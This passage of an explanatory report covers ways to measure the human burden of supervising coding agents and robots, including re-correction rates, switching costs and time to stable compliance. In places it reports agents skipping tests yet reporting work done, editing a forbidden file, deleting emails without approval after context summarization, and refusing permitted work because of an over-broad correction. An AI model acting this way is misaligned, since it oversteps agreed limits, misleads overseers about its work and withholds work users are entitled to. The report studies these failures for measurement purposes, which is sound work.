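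Experimenters can use mental arithmetic, sorting objects or reading email in the same way. Once they know the free time (FT) and the neglect tolerance, they can work out the interaction effort without ever timing it:

IE = NT × (1 − FT) / FT

For agent A's five corrections, this gives 10 × (1/6) / (5/6) = 2 minutes, as it should.

Performance on the second task measures free time only indirectly. Suppose a programmer solves 60 sums in an hour alone and 40 while supervising an agent. Some of the loss may come from stopping and starting, so the agent did not necessarily take a third of the programmer's attention. Olsen and Goodrich therefore treat the result as a unitless score for comparing interfaces. The second task may also change the supervision, because a programmer who is busy with sums may let errors through. The experimenter therefore needs to check the quality of the main work too,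 or an agent whose user stopped checking its work will seem the least demanding.

### When the clock starts

Steinfeld and colleagues suggest recording how many interventions occur per unit of time, how long each takes, and how quickly the operator responds.

Their division of the response time into stages, from delivering the request to carrying out the fix, is useful because each stage has a different remedy. A louder alert may help if people are slow to notice requests, but if they are slow to understand the situation, it would only annoy them, and the agent should explain itself better instead.

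Steinfeld and colleagues let response time start either when the robot asks for help or when the operator recognizes the problem. A coding agent that has broken an instruction usually hasn't asked for help, so timing has to start when the programmer recognizes the problem. Suppose agent A edits the interface file and the programmer notices six minutes later, then spends 90 seconds understanding the change and 30 seconds typing. The recorded response time is two minutes. The programmer spent no effort on the problem during the first six minutes, but the agent may have built a lot on the bad edit in that time, and someone will have to fix that work too.

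They also list the ratio of operator time to robot time. If an operator takes 5 minutes to enter a route that the robot then follows for an hour, the ratio is 1:12. Attention demand is slightly different because it divides operator time by the sum of operator and robot time, which gives 5/65, or 1/13. For agent A, the ratio is 1:5 and the attention demand is 1/6.

### The cost of switching

A person who stops writing an email to help an agent loses more than the time spent helping. They have to find the right window and work out what is going on, and afterwards they have to find their place in the email. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, include this in a formula for the burden on someone who takes over a robot's controls when it needs help:

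B = C × (L + I)

C is the number of times the person takes over. L is the time lost in switching control to the person and back. I is the average number of steps the person performs before returning control. Each step takes one unit of time.

Suppose one robot needs four takeovers of 2 steps and another needs two takeovers of 8 steps.

| Switching time | Four takeovers of 2 steps | Two takeovers of 8 steps |
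|---|---|---|
| L = 10 | 4 × (10 + 2) = 48 | 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 |
| L = 4 | 4 × (4 + 2) = 24 | 2 × (4 + 8) = 24 |
| L = 0 | 4 × (0 + 2) = 8 | 2 × (0 + 8) = 16 |

The second robot needs twice as much actual work from the person, but it is less of a burden once a switch takes more than 4 steps. Which robot is better therefore depends on what the person was doing in the meantime. L is close to zero for someone who is sitting and watching, but very large for someone who has to walk across a warehouse.

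The same applies to approval prompts. The 15 seconds assumed for each of agent A's prompts cover reading and clicking. If switching takes another 15 seconds per prompt, the 40 prompts take 20 minutes instead of 10. Answering them in ten groups of four would take 12.5 minutes, since the programmer would switch only ten times. But the agent would have to wait for answers, and people who see four prompts at once may be more likely to approve them out of habit.

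*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method from the same robotics group, tries to reduce switches in this way. In an older method, SafeDAgger, a robot calls for help when it predicts that its next action would differ too much from the supervisor's. The robot takes back control as soon as the predicted difference drops below the same threshold, so control can switch back and forth repeatedly. LazyDAgger keeps the supervisor in control until the robot's actions match the supervisor's much more closely. On three simulated legged robots, it made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger.

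The supervisor in those simulations was a program, so the results measure how often the robot switches but not how people cope. The group also ran a test with a human supervisor and a real robot that smoothed and folded fabric. Over ten trials each, SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions, and LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions. (This paper counts the switch there and the switch back separately.) LazyDAgger needed 9 more actions but 32 fewer switches, so it was less of a burden if a switch took more than 9/32, or 0.28, of the time of one action, which is true of almost any real job. LazyDAgger also finished 8 of its 10 trials, against 2 for SafeDAgger.

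### Ten people and three robots

With ThriftyDAgger, a robot asks for help when it is in an unfamiliar situation or seems likely to fail, and the user can set roughly how often it may ask. The robot needs fewer takeovers as it learns from them, but the ThriftyDAgger user study is more relevant here for how it measured the burden on people.

Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots that were trying to thread a ring over a peg. Each participant used all four methods, in random order. With three of the methods, participants played a card-matching memory game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With the fourth, HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to step in. The table gives the averages.

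| Method | Who decides on takeovers | Takeovers | Human actions | Pairs of cards found | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 198.0 | – | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 234.1 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 219.5 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 179.4 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure, and the card game may help explain why switching matters. Participants had about 260 seconds free from controlling robots with ThriftyDAgger and about 194 with LazyDAgger. That is a third more free time, but they found 58% more pairs. Longer uninterrupted stretches may have helped them remember the cards, although with ten people the difference could also be luck.

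The burden formula leaves out the time a person spends watching without intervening. With L = 10, it gives HG-DAgger a slightly lower burden than LazyDAgger, 304 steps against about 320, even though HG-DAgger's participants had to watch three robots for the entire run and could do nothing else. The recorded human time also leaves out watching. For HG-DAgger it was 533 seconds, which is the time participants spent at the controls, but the run lasted 793 seconds and needed their attention throughout. The formula works for someone who can leave until called. A programmer who watches the agent's every move, ready to press the stop key, is in the same position as the HG-DAgger participants, and a measure based on takeovers will miss most of the time and attention the session takes.

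### Asking people how hard it was

The formula didn't include the strain of watching, but participants noticed it. In the study by Hoque and colleagues, they rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more mentally demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of tracking three robots at once with HG-DAgger and the constant switching with SafeDAgger.

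Hoque and colleagues took their questions from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. The full questionnaire asks people to rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Steinfeld and colleagues note that researchers have used it widely with remotely operated robots, and that ratings generally fall as the robots become more autonomous. Hoque and colleagues used only two of the six scales, with answers from 1 to 5. A short version like this can be enough to compare methods within one study, but its scores can't be compared with full NASA-TLX scores from other studies.

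A questionnaire can measure worry, boredom and irritation, which timing can't. But it gives only one rating for a whole session, so a programmer who reports high frustration may have had one infuriating correction or forty pointless prompts. People also answer from memory, after they know how the work turned out.

### Coding time from screen recordings

Researchers can record the screen and label what the person is doing instead of relying on memory. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a trial run by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

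The team labelled 143 hours of recordings by activity, at a resolution of about ten seconds. The activities included writing code, testing, searching for information, prompting an AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and sitting idle. When AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. In a 60-minute session, that would be a little over 5 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up, most of which would not be reflected in a count of messages.

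This is the most detailed method here, but it takes a lot of work. Becker and colleagues were left with 84 usable hours because of problems with the recordings, developers' time reports and the rules of the experiment. The labels also don't cleanly separate corrections from other work. "Prompting" covers both complaints and new requests, and running the program to find out whether the AI broke it probably counts as "testing". Developers were idle somewhat more often when they could use AI, and a recording can't show whether they were thinking about its code or taking a break.

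Developers also spend time on work they later discard, and a measure based on the final code would miss that time. One developer described wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting everything and doing it by hand.

### What people believe about their own time

The trial is better known for finding that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. The 19% figure is out of date, because it describes tools from the first half of 2025, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and agents have improved enormously since. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still a reason to be cautious about asking people how much time an agent saves or adds.

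But the 19% itself comes from times that developers reported for each task. They may have known how long a task took but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. If so, a note that a programmer makes at the time, such as "4 minutes, fixing the agent's imports", is a much better source than an estimate at the end of the month that corrections took about a tenth of each day.

METR (2026) started a follow-up experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI on half of their tasks, even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they had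 held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, so the tasks on which AI helped most were probably missing from the data.

Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken them. An experiment that measures only total task time can't separate time spent correcting the agent from time spent waiting for it, and when people run several agents at once, even the total is unclear.

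METR still collects people's own estimates. In a May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported a smaller change in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

### Estimating human time from logs

Logs offer an easier way to estimate how long people were busy. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message to Claude Code. A window counted only once even if the person typed to two agents during it. The analysis covered 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff members in January 2026.

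This method handles several agents sensibly and needs no cameras or diaries, but it is far too coarse for individual corrections. Agent A's programmer sent 20 messages in an hour, probably at least one in every window, so the method would record 60 minutes of human time, compared with the 20 minutes estimated from corrections and prompts. A five-second remark about pnpm would count as ten minutes if it were the only message in its window. So would the remark about missing customers, even if the programmer had first read code for half an hour without typing.

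Shorter time windows would reduce the time counted for quick remarks but miss even more of the silent reading. The estimate would be better if it included other signs of activity, such as clicks on approval prompts, scrolling and switches between windows, and if a sample were checked against screen recordings.

In the same analysis, the staff member who ran the most agents averaged at least 2.3 at once on active days, not counting helper agents that the main agents had started. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. These averages are well below the 6 that the fan-out formula gives for agent A's corrections, and closer to the 2 or 3 it gives once prompts and reading are included. The comparison is loose because these people may have had no more work to hand out.

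## How often the same correction has to be repeated

The re-correction rate is the share of later opportunities at which the person must repeat a correction already given. A programmer who spends 2 minutes on a correction loses little time if the agent follows it for the rest of the session. But if the agent breaks the same instruction at every third opportunity, the programmer has to spend those 2 minutes again each time, and probably gets more annoyed with each repeat.

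### Calculating the re-correction rate

The calculation has four steps:

1. Group the corrections by the standing instruction they enforce.
2. For each instruction, find the first correction and list every opportunity after it.
3. Count the later opportunities at which the person corrected the agent again.
4. Add up the repeats for all instructions and divide by the total number of later opportunities.

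For agent A's invented session, this gives:

| Standing instruction | First correction (turn) | Later opportunities (turns) | Repeated corrections (turns) | Repeated errors (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the project's package manager | 2 | 5 (5, 8, 11, 14, 18) | 1 (5) | 1 (5) |
| Run the tests before reporting done | 4 | 4 (7, 10, 15, 19) | 1 (10) | 2 (10, 15) |
| Leave the interface file alone | 9 | 2 (13, 17) | 0 | 0 |
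| Total | | 11 | 2 | 3 |

The re-correction rate is 2/11, or 18%. Turn 3, where agent A left the interface file alone, doesn't count because the programmer hadn't yet corrected the agent on that instruction.

The programmer had to repeat a correction at 2 of the 11 later opportunities (18%), but agent A broke a corrected instruction at 3 of them (27%), because the programmer missed the skipped test run at turn 15. The 18% re-correction rate measures the burden on the programmer, so it depends on which mistakes the programmer catches. If the programmer had also let the mistake at turn 10 pass, that rate would have halved to 9%, while the agent's rate would have stayed at 27%.

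Repeats also made up 2 of the 5 corrections, or 40%. This share helps show whether the agent needs a better memory, since a perfect one would have saved the programmer at most those two corrections. But it is a poor way to compare agents. If agent A had made ten more unrelated errors that each needed one correction, the share would have dropped to 2/15, or 13%, although the agent forgot just as much.

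None of these figures measures whether the corrections had any effect. An agent that ignored every correction and broke its instructions at random 27% of the time would also score about 27%. Comparing the error rate before and after the first correction doesn't solve this, because the "before" period always ends with the error that prompted the correction. A fair test would be to run the same later tasks with and without the correction, much as McMillan did by leaving an instruction out.

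Eleven opportunities is also a small sample. Even if they were independent, 2 repeats in 11 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 48%, so a reliable estimate requires data from many sessions.

### Deciding when two corrections are the same

Grouping the corrections is harder than the arithmetic. Suppose the programmer typed "use pnpm, not npm" at turns 2 and 5, "run the tests before you say you're done" at turn 4, and "how can this be finished if nothing has tested it?" at turn 10. Suppose also that all five corrected errors happened because the agent's software had failed to load the context file containing the three instructions.

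| Corrections count as the same if they share | Groups | Later opportunities | Repeats | Re-correction rate | Repeats as a share of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 4 | 13 | 1 | 8% | 20% |
| A rule | 3 | 11 | 2 | 18% | 40% |
| An underlying cause | 1 | 14 | 4 | 29% | 80% |

Matching by wording treats the two complaints about tests as separate instructions, so it misses a repeat and counts turns 15 and 19 twice. Matching by cause counts everything after turn 2 as a repeat. The same session can therefore give a rate of 8% or 29%.

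Matching corrections by rule is usually best, because rules define the opportunities and a second person can check the grouping. An engineer may care more about the cause, since fixing the file loading would have removed all five errors, but a session log rarely shows the cause. Rules can be broad ("check your work") or narrow ("run the tests"), so it helps to write them down before reading the corrections.

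Software can do the matching, but the result depends on how a match is defined. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports a run of 500 tasks with 142 failures. The software treated two failures as related if the descriptions of the errors and their causes had a similarity score above 0.8. By this standard, 81% of the failures had at least one related failure later, and 51% had five or more. A stricter threshold would lower these figures, and they leave out later tasks in which the same failure could have happened but didn't.

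*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting a wrong answer to a problem as a repeat only if it has the same error signature as an earlier one. The repeat rate is the number of repeats divided by the number of wrong answers. Agent A would score 3/6, or 50%, if each broken rule counted as a signature. Corrections typed by people rarely match each other this exactly.

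Instructions can also change during a session. The tool built by Zhou and colleagues compares each new correction with its existing rules, then keeps, revises, replaces or adds a rule. A request for more detail "this time" leaves a rule about short answers in place, but a request for more detail "from now on" changes it. Likewise, when counting repeats, if the programmer moves the project from pnpm to npm at turn 11, a later "use npm" is the first correction of a new instruction.

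### Corrections that are ignored, lost or taken too far

Agent A's two repeats happened for different reasons. It used the wrong package manager at turn 5, its first opportunity after the correction, so the correction had shown no effect yet. It followed the instruction about tests at turn 7 but broke it at turn 10. Clearer wording might have helped with the package manager, but the agent had already shown it could follow the instruction about tests.

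*KEEPER* (2026) describes both problems in an agent that keeps notes about its surroundings. The agent recorded that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance, when it was actually in the kitchen and the pot was empty. It corrected its location but later got it wrong again. It never corrected the note about the pot, despite repeatedly seeing that it was empty.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use good feedback. Whenever a model answered a question wrong, a second model that knew the right answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer, and the first model tried again, for up to ten rounds. Accuracy mostly improved in the first two to four rounds, then leveled off below what the feedback should have made possible. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being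 told those were wrong.

The researchers then looked at why Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, still got some problems wrong after ten rounds. Depending on the test, 63% to 100% of these cases were due to the model failing to use clear and accurate feedback. These percentages leave out the problems the models had already fixed, so they don't mean that the models ignored most feedback. The models are also old by now.

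A newer study, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), found a similar pattern when models revised text to meet exact requirements. In 85% of the runs that failed to reach a required length, the model repeated an entire earlier output. Runs with such a repeat in the first four revisions were less likely to succeed in the next four. When an agent returns the same wrong output, it may therefore help to try something other than repeating the correction.

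A correction can fail for reasons other than the agent ignoring it. Nanda and colleagues read a sample of cases at Meta in which the agent had not recovered after an automatic correction. The agent had disregarded the advice in 37% of them. In others, it had stopped too early (22%), the editor or tools had broken down (19%), or it faced a difficult conflict between versions of the code (11%). A person would probably need to step in again in many of these cases, but getting the agent to follow corrections more reliably would fix only some of them.

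Other repairs work once and then fail. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested an agent that wrote itself a lesson after repairing a mistake and then attempted the same task again. The repairs held through a second encounter 77% of the time and through a third 67% of the time. For an agent without the lessons, the figures were 52% and 43%, perhaps partly because some of its first successes were luck. The agents repaired their own mistakes, so the results may not apply directly to corrections from people.

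An agent can also apply a correction too broadly. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that had learned to read long lists page by page and stop when a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the service sent 5 items at a time, so the agent stopped after one page and failed a task that it had previously completed. The lesson looked well supported because it had come up in many earlier episodes, but someone had to rewrite it by hand.

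Over-broad corrections need to be counted separately. Suppose the programmer asks agent A to add a function to the interface file, and the agent refuses because of the correction at turn 9. The programmer then has to correct the effect of that earlier correction. This adds work, but the re-correction rate for the interface file stays at zero because the programmer isn't repeating the original instruction.

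### Losing a correction in a long conversation

A correction can be stored in the conversation, an instruction file, a memory that carries over between sessions, or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). By default it is stored only in the conversation, so it is lost when the person starts a new chat. Even while the full conversation is available, the model may use it badly.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving math problems. The model received the whole instruction at once in one condition, and piece by piece from a user simulator in another. For example, a math problem about how long it takes to make 60 snowballs when some keep melting became five short messages.

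Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39% lower on average when the information was spread over several messages. Putting the same pieces into a single message kept about 95% of the original performance, so splitting the information lost little of it. The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on their wrong answers.

The later messages in these conversations added information rather than correcting the model for breaking an instruction, but the model still had to revise earlier work in light of them. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 when given the full instruction at once, 59 when given it in pieces, and 65 when the simulated user also restated everything so far in every message. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 87, 50 and 62. For both models, restating closed less than a third of the gap between the pieces and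 the full instruction.

Those models are out of date, but newer ones still have the problem. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same method with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found losses that varied with the task and the model. They then replaced each model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again, which raised scores by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100.

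The effect was larger in some conversations. Among 237 that had gone badly, replacing a single earlier answer improved the result in 64%. The researchers tried several replacements in each conversation, which made a chance improvement more likely, but a check on one model found a gain beyond what rerunning the conversation would produce. An agent's earlier mistakes can evidently lead it to repeat the same error. Starting a new chat removes those mistakes, but it also removes any correction that isn't stored elsewhere.

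New work can also undo old work. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FronTalk*, had 20 models build websites over 100 simulated conversations of ten turns each. They measured how many features worked when the model delivered them but had stopped working by the end:

forgetting rate = 1 − (earlier features still working at the end / features working when delivered)

If a model's features passed 40 checks when it delivered them and 34 of those still passed at the end, the forgetting rate would be 15%. With written instructions, the rates ranged from about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47% for one open model. The team then had another agent test each version of the site against both old and new instructions and send back the faults it found. That agent, rather than the user, found and repeated the corrections, and forgetting fell to nearly zero for the models tested this way.

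### Losing a correction in a summary

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the agent's software usually asks the model to summarize the work so far, discards the full conversation and continues from the summary. If the summary leaves out a correction, the agent no longer has access to it, and the person may never find out why the agent stopped following it.

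Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions from Baumann and colleagues' collection. They used a language model to list 269 requirements that users had given before a summary, then checked which ones the next summary contained.

| What the user had specified | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
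| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |
| All requirements | 19% |

All three of agent A's instructions belong to the more fragile types. An agent can often reread its files to work out which features it was building, but the files don't show that the programmer wanted the tests run first. The exact figures are uncertain, because the overall loss was 24.5% when a different model judged the results.

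The losses build up because each summary starts from the previous one. In a separate test, agents received three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the software's instructions told the model to keep the user's constraints. The results varied widely by model, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.7 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.5.

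A missing instruction doesn't always lead to an error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for approval before acting. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was summarized, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary left out the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%). It also did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary kept the constraint.

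When the user restated the constraint right after the summary, deletions still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions. Such a reminder isn't a correction, because the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong, but it takes the user effort and is worth counting separately.

In their wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of constraints on average, a far smaller share than in the real coding sessions. These tests usually placed one constraint at the start of a very long and often unrelated conversation. They mostly used smaller open models, along with two simpler methods that kept none of the constraints, so the 17% probably understates what a leading coding agent would keep. A separate program that copied constraints out of the conversation and attached them to the summary kept more than 90%.

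Since summaries can cause repeated corrections, it makes sense to record when each summary happens and calculate the re-correction rate separately for instructions that have been through a summary and those that haven't.

### Files, memories and model weights

An agent can reread a correction saved in an instruction file after the conversation is summarized or a new chat starts. But someone has to add the correction and remove it when it no longer applies, and the agent may still not follow it.

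Memory tools save the person from repeating some corrections by recording them and retrieving them later. They also add ways for a correction to get lost. The tool may not save it, may save it wrongly, or may not retrieve it when it matters. It may also keep an old note that contradicts the correction.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that had saved a user's claim in their notes during one chat and could rely on it in another. When the user took the claim back in conversation, later failures fell by less than 3 percentage points, from 36.3% to 33.6% in one agent and from 37.9% to 35.1% in the other. Explicitly telling the agents to edit their notes reduced failures by more than 5 points. A correction that changes the agent's next answer may therefore leave the mistake in its notes.

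Ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights. A developer can train a model on users' corrections, but Jiang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that new training can overwrite what a model had learned, and that more than a few targeted edits can damage its performance on unrelated questions. The person who made the correction usually can't inspect or repair the weights. If the provider switches to a model without that training, the correction is lost.

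### Adding up the cost of repeated edits

Another approach is to add up the work of correcting the agent over time, as Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) did for writing assistants in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. In each of 200 rounds, an agent wrote a summary or an email and a simulated user edited it. They measured each edit as the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the agent's text into the user's version. The sum over all rounds is the cumulative edit cost.

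If an agent ends each of ten emails with the same six-token closing line and the user removes it every time, the user deletes 60 tokens in total. If the agent learns from the first edit, the total is 6. A total that keeps rising at the same pace suggests that the agent isn't learning. Tracking the total doesn't require anyone to decide which edits are repeats.

The simulated user wanted different styles for different kinds of documents, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and playful stories for children's news. An agent that used bullet points everywhere would need more edits. The total therefore includes edits caused by applying a preference too broadly, which the re-correction rate doesn't count.

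The number of edited tokens is a poor measure of effort, though, so for coding agents it would be better to add up the minutes spent on corrections. If each of agent A's five corrections took 2 minutes, the two repeats account for 4 of the 10 minutes.

### The closest published figures

No published study appears to report a re-correction rate in the sense used here. Measuring one would require a person who is free to repeat a correction, a way to match that correction to an earlier one, and a list of the later occasions when the agent could have repeated the mistake. The log studies include people who could repeat a correction, but a label such as "pushback" doesn't link a complaint to an earlier one.

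Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring how often the same correction has to be repeated. They took 32 long transcripts from about two months of one user's work with coding agents and found 142 cases where they could pair a correction with behavior that violated it. They then gave six models 19 later tasks where such corrections applied, with 29 individual checks. The task descriptions didn't mention the corrections.

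| What the models had from earlier corrections | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by a memory tool | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with automatic checks | 70.1% |

With the memory tool, the models still violated 57.5% of the checks. If a person noticed and corrected every violation, the re-correction rate would also be 57.5%, so that is an upper limit for these tasks. Compared with the first row, the saved notes seem to have prevented some errors but left most of them. Agent A's session has no such comparison. The rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers chose preferences that had caused repeated trouble.

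The same records give a rough estimate of how many corrections were repeats. The researchers set aside 19 cases for testing and reduced the other 123 to 29 rules. If each case was a separate correction, at least 94 of the 123 (76%) repeated one the user had already made. That is nearly twice agent A's 40%, but it covers two months instead of one hour, so the user had far more time to repeat a correction.

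## How long it takes until a correction holds

The re-correction rate measures how often a person has to repeat a correction, but not when the repeating stops. Two agents could each need two repeats in an hour. The programmer can soon stop checking that instruction if an agent needs both repeats in the first ten minutes, but has to keep checking throughout if the second comes near the end.

Time to stable compliance runs from the first time a human corrects the agent on an instruction to the start of a run of m opportunities in a row where the agent follows it, with m chosen in advance. If m is 3, the measurement ends at the first of the three opportunities.

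### Settling times and learning criteria

Control engineers have long measured something similar, called settling time. When someone turns a thermostat up to 20 degrees, the room may overshoot, cool too far and then level off. The settling time is how long the temperature takes to enter a narrow band around its final value, usually within 2% or 5%, and stay there, so passing through 20 degrees on the way up doesn't count.

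An engineer can usually wait until the temperature stops changing, but a session may end before the agent's behavior settles. Psychologists avoid this problem by counting the trials that a person or animal needs to reach a set criterion, such as a number of correct responses in a row. *Human latent inhibition*, which concerns how familiarity with a signal affects later learning about it, reports that the usual criterion in that field is five in a row. *Changes in P3b Latency and Amplitude Reflect Expertise Acquisition*, which used a football task, required four in a row for each signal.

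A single trial count doesn't show what was slow to learn. As *Human latent inhibition* points out, someone who took 16 trials may have been slow to learn when to respond or slow to learn when to hold back. For agents, it helps to calculate the time separately for each instruction and to report the corrections along the way. An agent that broke an instruction at ten opportunities in a row and then followed it would get the same time as one that broke it only at the first and the tenth.

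### Agent A's three instructions

In agent A's invented session, the programmer first corrected its choice of package manager at turn 2. Agent A got it wrong again at turn 5, then right at turns 8, 11, 14 and 18. The first run of three correct choices starts at turn 8, so the instruction took 6 turns to settle.

| Standing instruction | m = 3 | m = 2, full record | m = 2, judged from corrections alone |
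|---|---|---|---|
| Use the project's package manager | 6 turns | 6 turns | 6 turns |
| Run the tests before reporting done | Not settled | Not settled | 11 turns |
| Leave the interface file alone | Not settled | 4 turns | 4 turns |

Two instructions had not settled with m = 3. Agent A kept skipping the tests, but it left the interface file alone at both opportunities after the correction. It may have learned the instruction about the file immediately, but the session was too short to tell.

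Lowering m to 2 fixes this for the interface file but gives a false result for the tests. Agent A skipped the tests at turn 15, and the programmer missed it. Someone working from the programmer's corrections would find complaints only about turns 4 and 10, count turns 15 and 19 as a run of two, and conclude that the instruction settled after 11 turns. Measured from corrections alone, any agent will seem to settle once the person stops checking.

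### How long a run to require

A short run of compliance can also happen by luck. In McMillan's experiment, the agent omitted the required comment at least once in 756 of the 1,150 sessions that included the instruction, and in half of those the first omission came by the fourth function. After the first omission, the agent still complied 55% of the time, although nobody had corrected it.

An agent that complied at random 55% of the time would have about a 61% chance of complying three times in a row somewhere in ten opportunities, and about a 16% chance of complying five times in a row. So m = 3 is rather weak evidence that a correction has taken hold, at least for an agent this erratic. But with m = 5, none of agent A's instructions could have settled. Even the package manager instruction came up only five times after the first correction (at turns 5, 8, 11, 14 and 18), and agent A got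 the first of those wrong.

Animal researchers also have to choose how strict a learning criterion to use. *Multiple factors affect discrimination learning performance, but not between-individual variation* compared six criteria for wild birds learning which feeder would give them food. It found that 221 birds met the loosest criterion, 80% correct over 10 visits, and 205 met the strictest, 90% over 30 visits. The researchers chose 80% over 20 visits. Over all their later visits combined, 166 of 221 birds were correct at least 80% of the time, so about a quarter fell below the required accuracy after meeting the criterion.

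A percentage like this allows an occasional slip, which seems reasonable for an instruction about comment style. For an instruction not to delete anything without approval, an unbroken run of compliance is the better test.

### Turns, minutes or corrections

The package manager issue took 6 turns and 2 corrections to settle, or about 18 minutes at agent A's average of 3 minutes per turn. Turns, corrections and minutes each bias the measurement in a different way.

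The number of turns until a correction holds depends on how often the instruction applies. Suppose an agent always needs two corrections before it complies. This takes 2 turns if the instruction applies at every turn, but 10 if it applies at every fifth turn. Counting opportunities, meaning the occasions when the instruction applies, gives 2 in both cases. McMillan's data also support counting opportunities, since compliance was more closely associated with the number of functions the agent had written than with the number of turns or elapsed time.

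Minutes are useful for planning because they help the programmer decide how long to keep watching. But they make a fast agent seem to learn quickly, and they include any breaks the programmer takes. The number of corrections comes closest to measuring the burden on the person, but it also falls when the programmer misses errors. Opportunities and corrections together are probably the best choice for comparing agents.

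### Sessions that end too soon

Two of agent A's three instructions had not settled with m = 3 when the session ended. Such cases are right-censored, meaning the true time is longer than the observed time by an unknown amount. Leaving them out makes agents look better than they are, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

Researchers sometimes leave out subjects that don't reach the criterion in time. In *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, the researchers removed seven rats that failed to reach the criterion within six sessions. The remaining 24 needed 37.75 trials on average. The removal made sense because the next stage of the experiment required trained rats, but the average describes only rats that learned within the limit.

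Another shortcut is to treat unfinished cases as if they finished at the last moment. *Revisiting Wittgenstein's puzzle* did this with people learning to sort things into categories. In one group nobody reached the criterion, so everyone received the same score of 640 trials. This was a cautious choice for that study because it understated how far the worst group lagged behind, but it doesn't show how long those people would have needed.

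The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses unfinished cases for as long as they lasted. Take ten more invented sessions, each with one corrected instruction. In five of them the instruction settled, after 3, 5, 5, 8 and 12 turns. The other five ended unsettled, after 4, 6, 9, 10 and 15 turns. At each turn where an instruction settled, the calculation multiplies the share still unsettled by the fraction of the remaining sessions that stayed unsettled:

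| Turns since the first correction | Sessions still unsettled and running | Settled at this point | Share still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 0.90 × 6/8 = 0.675 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.675 × 4/5 = 0.54 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.54 × 1/2 = 0.27 |

The session that ended after 4 turns is one of the ten counted at turn 3, but it is no longer counted at turn 5. The median is 12 turns, the point where the share first falls to half or below. Counting only the five settled cases would give a median of 5, and treating all ten as settled when they ended would give 7.

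The median of 12 turns is fragile because only two sessions were still running by then. If the session that settled at turn 12 had ended at turn 11 without settling, the share would have stayed at 0.54 and there would be no median to report. The whole curve is therefore worth showing, with the number of sessions remaining at each point.

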